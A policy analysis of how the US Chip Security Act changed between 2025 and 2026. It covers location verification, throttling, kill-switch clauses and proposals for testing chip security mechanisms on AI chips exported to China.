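Most of the changes appeared within ten weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision dated 15 July, doubled the deadline for location verification to a year and the deadline for the assessment to two years. It let on-site audits and company certifications count as chip security mechanisms. It also directed Commerce to develop incentives for adopting stronger mechanisms, such as faster export licensing, instead of developing requirements as the original bill had directed. The draft added a clause on kill switches.

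The July edits also appear to delete workload verification and functionality modification from the study. A clean draft of 29 August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), lists neither. But both drafts still said that Commerce "shall" require the mechanisms its assessment supported. They also mistakenly gave Commerce two years to finish the assessment but only one year to report its results.

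The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The passage Rehman quotes from that version no longer requires location verification. Commerce would have had a year to require a mechanism that could reliably reveal illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", "to the maximum extent practicable", and could have chosen among audits, location checks and other options.

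Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the Act's sponsor in the House, then rewrote it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House version dated 28 June 2026 also puts a study before the first requirement. Commerce would report on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. Commerce would have to require mechanisms only to the extent that its own report recommended them. The 2025 drafts required exporters to report tampering, but in this version the final rule "may include" that duty.

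The amendment also requires a second study within two years to identify "enhancements" to the first mechanisms. Its list of topics still includes tamper prevention, cost, new vulnerabilities and circumvention at scale, but drops workload verification and functionality modification. If Commerce finds an enhancement appropriate, it "may" require that enhancement within two more years.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
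|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Location verification within a year | A mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, within a year |
| Deadline for studying stronger measures | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Tamper prevention listed in the study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functionality modification and workload verification listed | Yes | No | No |
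| If the study supports a mechanism | Commerce must require it within two years | Commerce must require it within two years | Commerce may require it within two years |
| Kill-switch clause | No | Yes | Yes |

The study's purpose also changed. The study in the Senate bill was about additional mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use, while the one in the June amendment is about enhancements that help detect illegal diversion. Anti-tamper protection fits the new purpose because it protects the key that a location check relies on, but a throttle fits poorly because slowing a chip does not reveal where it is.

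Commerce could still study throttling, because the amendment keeps the catch-all for other ways to prevent unauthorised use. But it could also submit a complete report without mentioning throttling, which the original bill would not have allowed.

### Why the kill-switch clause is not a ban

Under the June clause, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality. The examples are a kill switch and a geofencing mechanism, which would let a chip work only inside a set area. The clause also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

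This limits what the Act orders Commerce to do, but not what Commerce may choose to do. To stop Commerce from requiring throttles, Congress would have to write something like "the Secretary may not require" them.

Two other provisions support this reading. One preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers under existing export law. The other lets the department require "additional mechanisms" after the second study, without excluding any that affect how a chip works. CSIS nevertheless describes the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip "without due process". The 2025 House drafts and the June amendment contain no such prohibition and don't mention due process.

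The clause mattered more in 2025, when Commerce had a duty to require whatever its study supported and the clause exempted throttles and off-switches from that duty. The June amendment removed the duty for every mechanism in the second study, leaving the clause little to exempt. The clause still applies to the first requirement, where Commerce has to act. A company could not argue, for example, that the Act obliges Commerce to make chips shut down after a failed location check.

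The clause's effect on anti-tamper protection depends on the type of protection. A seal or a hard resin does not hinder a chip's functionality. A package that erases keys and stops the chip from starting arguably does, though only after someone has interfered with it. Under a separate clause, the Act does not direct Commerce to mandate location verification that requires physical changes to hardware. That clause doesn't mention tamper sensors or protective enclosures.

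The kill-switch clause could still influence a decision. If Commerce imposed a throttle, a chipmaker challenging it in court would probably cite the clause as evidence that Congress had not wanted one. An official reluctant to impose a throttle could cite the clause too.

### The negotiated defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The bill includes three measures on chip exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026): the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. On 9 December, the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers.

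Shortly before the release, the Act gained the support of Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which had received Cotton's original bill in May 2025. Scott first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank, also publicised a letter urging House leaders to keep three chip-export provisions in the final bill.

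The Act's inclusion does not show which of the June terms survived, because Huizenga's amendment was a proposal and negotiators can rewrite provisions when they combine the two chambers' bills. How the final version treats throttling depends on whether the study has to cover functionality modification, whether Commerce "shall" or "may" require what the study supports, and whether the kill-switch clause has become a real prohibition.

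The final vote will be weak evidence of what members of Congress think of those details, because they have to accept or reject the whole package. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, which cover subjects as different as aircraft purchases, water projects and forests.

### The case for waiting

The argument for requiring location checks first and studying the stronger measures has three premises. One is that existing chips can run location checks. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the necessary technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, points to working prototypes on H100s and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible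 to develop".

This evidence is fairly strong for the chips but weaker for the service that would check them. CSIS notes that the worldwide network of trusted servers does not exist yet and would take international coordination to build. The later drafts reduce the problem by letting Commerce accept audits where location checks would not work.

Anti-tamper protection and throttling may need new hardware. CSIS writes that major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years from concept through validation. It raises this as an objection to the original 180-day deadline for location verification, but the objection is stronger for a bonded sensor die or a new throttling circuit.

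The need for new hardware is not a reason to delay all the stronger measures, because versions of some could work with existing chips. Petrie estimated that manufacturers could deploy offline licences in about a year through a firmware update. Exporters could put numbered seals on servers without changing the chips. These versions would be easier to defeat than ones that use new hardware.

The last premise, that nobody has measured the costs and risks, is largely correct because the new throttling circuits and embedded off-switches exist only in simulations or on paper. CSIS therefore recommends that NIST lead an independent feasibility review before the government mandates any chip-level control, including location verification. This makes CSIS's position more cautious than the Act's.

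Together, the premises are a good reason not to require a throttle yet. They don't justify removing functionality modification from the study, because a study could measure the unknown costs. They also don't explain why "shall" became "may". If a study found that a throttle was cheap, reliable and safe, the premises would no longer be a reason to wait.

The original bill already let Commerce weigh diplomacy and sales as well as technical findings, because it required a mechanism only after the department judged one appropriate. The change to "may" lets the department judge a mechanism appropriate and still not require it.

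### The case against waiting

Adding anti-tamper protection later is risky because location checks depend on it to keep the chip's key secret. If Commerce required location checks in 2027 but key protection only in 2030, skilled smugglers would have about three years to extract keys and defeat the checks, though the checks would still catch less capable smugglers.

Commerce could narrow the gap under the June amendment. Its 210-day report must identify research that could make the first mechanisms more robust, and Commerce could use the report to recommend better key protection, though the amendment would not require it to.

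The timetable is also long. If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Original bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | End of June 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Study of stronger measures | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger measures | End of 2029, if Commerce found any appropriate | End of 2030, if Commerce chose to impose one |

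Nvidia's A100 and H100 came out two years apart, so at that pace four years would cover about two generations of its data-centre chips. Chips sold before the requirement would also remain in use. Based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long older chips take to become obsolete, protected chips would not replace them in the most advanced AI work until between autumn 2033 and late 2034.

The wait could be even longer, because the June amendment requires Commerce to repeat the second study every year for three years. If the department first found a throttle appropriate in the last of these studies, at the end of 2031, it would have until the end of 2033 to require one.

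Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that some of the Act's deadlines fall later than Rehman expects very advanced AI to arrive, but notes that the deadlines are maximums and urges Commerce to act much sooner. The second two-year period is easier to defend than the first. A chip designer that waited for the final rule before starting work would need two to three years, so a shorter period might be impossible to meet. The study in the first period has no such constraint, because much of the testing could begin as soon as the Act became law.

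Asking for more evidence before any deployment can also be circular. Trade associations argued that location verification must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system worldwide before deploying it. The problem would be worse for a throttle, because few customers would volunteer to test one.

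The June amendment lets Commerce vary the first requirement by region and company, according to the risk of diversion. If Commerce treated stronger measures the same way, it could start with a trial in a few high-risk destinations and expand it only if they worked.

Rehman also objects to the audits that can replace location checks. The committee's text describes them only as "periodic", so they need not be random or at short notice. An owner that knew when the auditors were coming could move incriminating equipment before they arrived. The first requirement might then be much weaker than the location checks that the original bill required, while anything stronger would still be years away.

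### What sponsors and industry have said

In their public statements, the sponsors explain why they want the Act but not why they deferred the stronger measures. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said the United States needs confidence that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military. Huizenga told Ripon Advance that the Act would expand good security practices and encourage "innovative technologies". Neither statement mentions functionality modification.

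In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the Act's mandates might be infeasible. The objection concerns tracking, so it is not evidence about throttling or anti-tamper protection. By then, the House drafts also accepted audits and company certifications, so the objection applies mainly to location checks over a network, which Newsroom America describes as the toughest option.

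Foster's account of Nvidia's private view is also about tracking. In an MIT Technology Review article published on 12 November 2026, he said that Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that the company "never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster has an interest in showing that the Act is practical.

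His account is still plausible, because it agrees with Nvidia's statement that software-based checks are feasible to develop. It also conflicts less with the association's objection than it seems to, because Nvidia's engineers may be confident that they can build a location check, while the association doubts that it would work reliably in thousands of data centres.

The reason throttling was dropped from the study has to be inferred. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the association, lengthened the deadlines, but offers no direct evidence. The same pressure could explain the other changes, since nearly all of them reduced what chipmakers might have to do. CSIS reports that chipmakers worry less about the technical burden of such features than about losing the trust of foreign customers. Removing throttling from the Act would do more to relieve that worry than longer deadlines,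 which would do little.

The kill-switch clause was already in the draft of 15 July 2025, more than two weeks before China summoned Nvidia over the H20 and before Nvidia published its statement against kill switches, so neither event can have prompted it. Private lobbying or earlier public warnings about backdoors might have prompted it.

The sponsors may also have wanted a bill that nearly everyone could support. The committee's unanimous vote is consistent with that, but members might have voted the same way if the study had still included throttling, because a study would not require anyone to throttle chips, particularly after "shall" was changed to "may".

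### What a useful study would test

The Act treats each method separately, but the value of anti-tamper protection depends on what it protects, so a useful study would test combinations. One team of attackers could try to defeat a location check on an ordinary H100, and another could try to defeat the same check on a chip with better key protection. Researchers could compare the teams' costs per chip to measure how much the protection adds. They could then add a throttle and measure how much computing power a successful smuggler would still get.

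The throttle needs to be tested on silicon. Commerce could not afford to design a full AI chip, but a small test chip could show whether the circuits work and how hard they are to bypass. It would not show how a sensor layer performs under 700 watts of heat, or how a throttle affects a training run on thousands of chips. To test those, Commerce would need a chipmaker to put experimental features into some of its own products.

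The study should separately measure how much the throttle slows reading prompts, generating replies and training, because an average could hide that the throttle barely slows one of them.

Mistaken triggers would be easier to study, because the trigger can be tested without connecting it to a throttle. Lawful data centres could run the licence or location check in the background and record each time it would have slowed a chip. Nobody would lose computing power, and the test would include real network failures and maintenance.

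Such a trial would have to be large. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one chip in 100,000 triggers by mistake each month, the researchers would need about 300,000 chip-months without a false trigger. That means 25,000 chips for a year, or 100,000 chips for three months. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already monitors enough GPUs for a trial of this size, but Nvidia and its customers would have to cooperate. The trial would need to run longer to catch rare faults that affect a whole data centre at once.

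To measure new vulnerabilities, the researchers would need to attack the licensing service as well as the chip. They could give one team a stolen signing key, count how many lawful chips it could disable, and time the operators' recovery. The results would be more useful than a general statement about whether a throttle is a backdoor.

Commerce may not have enough money for all this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provided the funds. At $25,000 each, 100 chips for destructive testing would cost $2.5 million, about a fifth of that. A serious attempt to imitate a well-funded laboratory would cost far more. Chipmakers could donate hardware, but they should not choose the testers or control what the testers publish.

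Commerce should also decide before the tests what results would justify a requirement, and publish those thresholds. For example, it could set a maximum rate of false triggers and a minimum cost of unlocking each chip. Under the June amendment, the department could receive excellent results and still do nothing. Published thresholds would not force it to act, but Congress would know whether a mechanism had failed the tests or had passed and been ignored.
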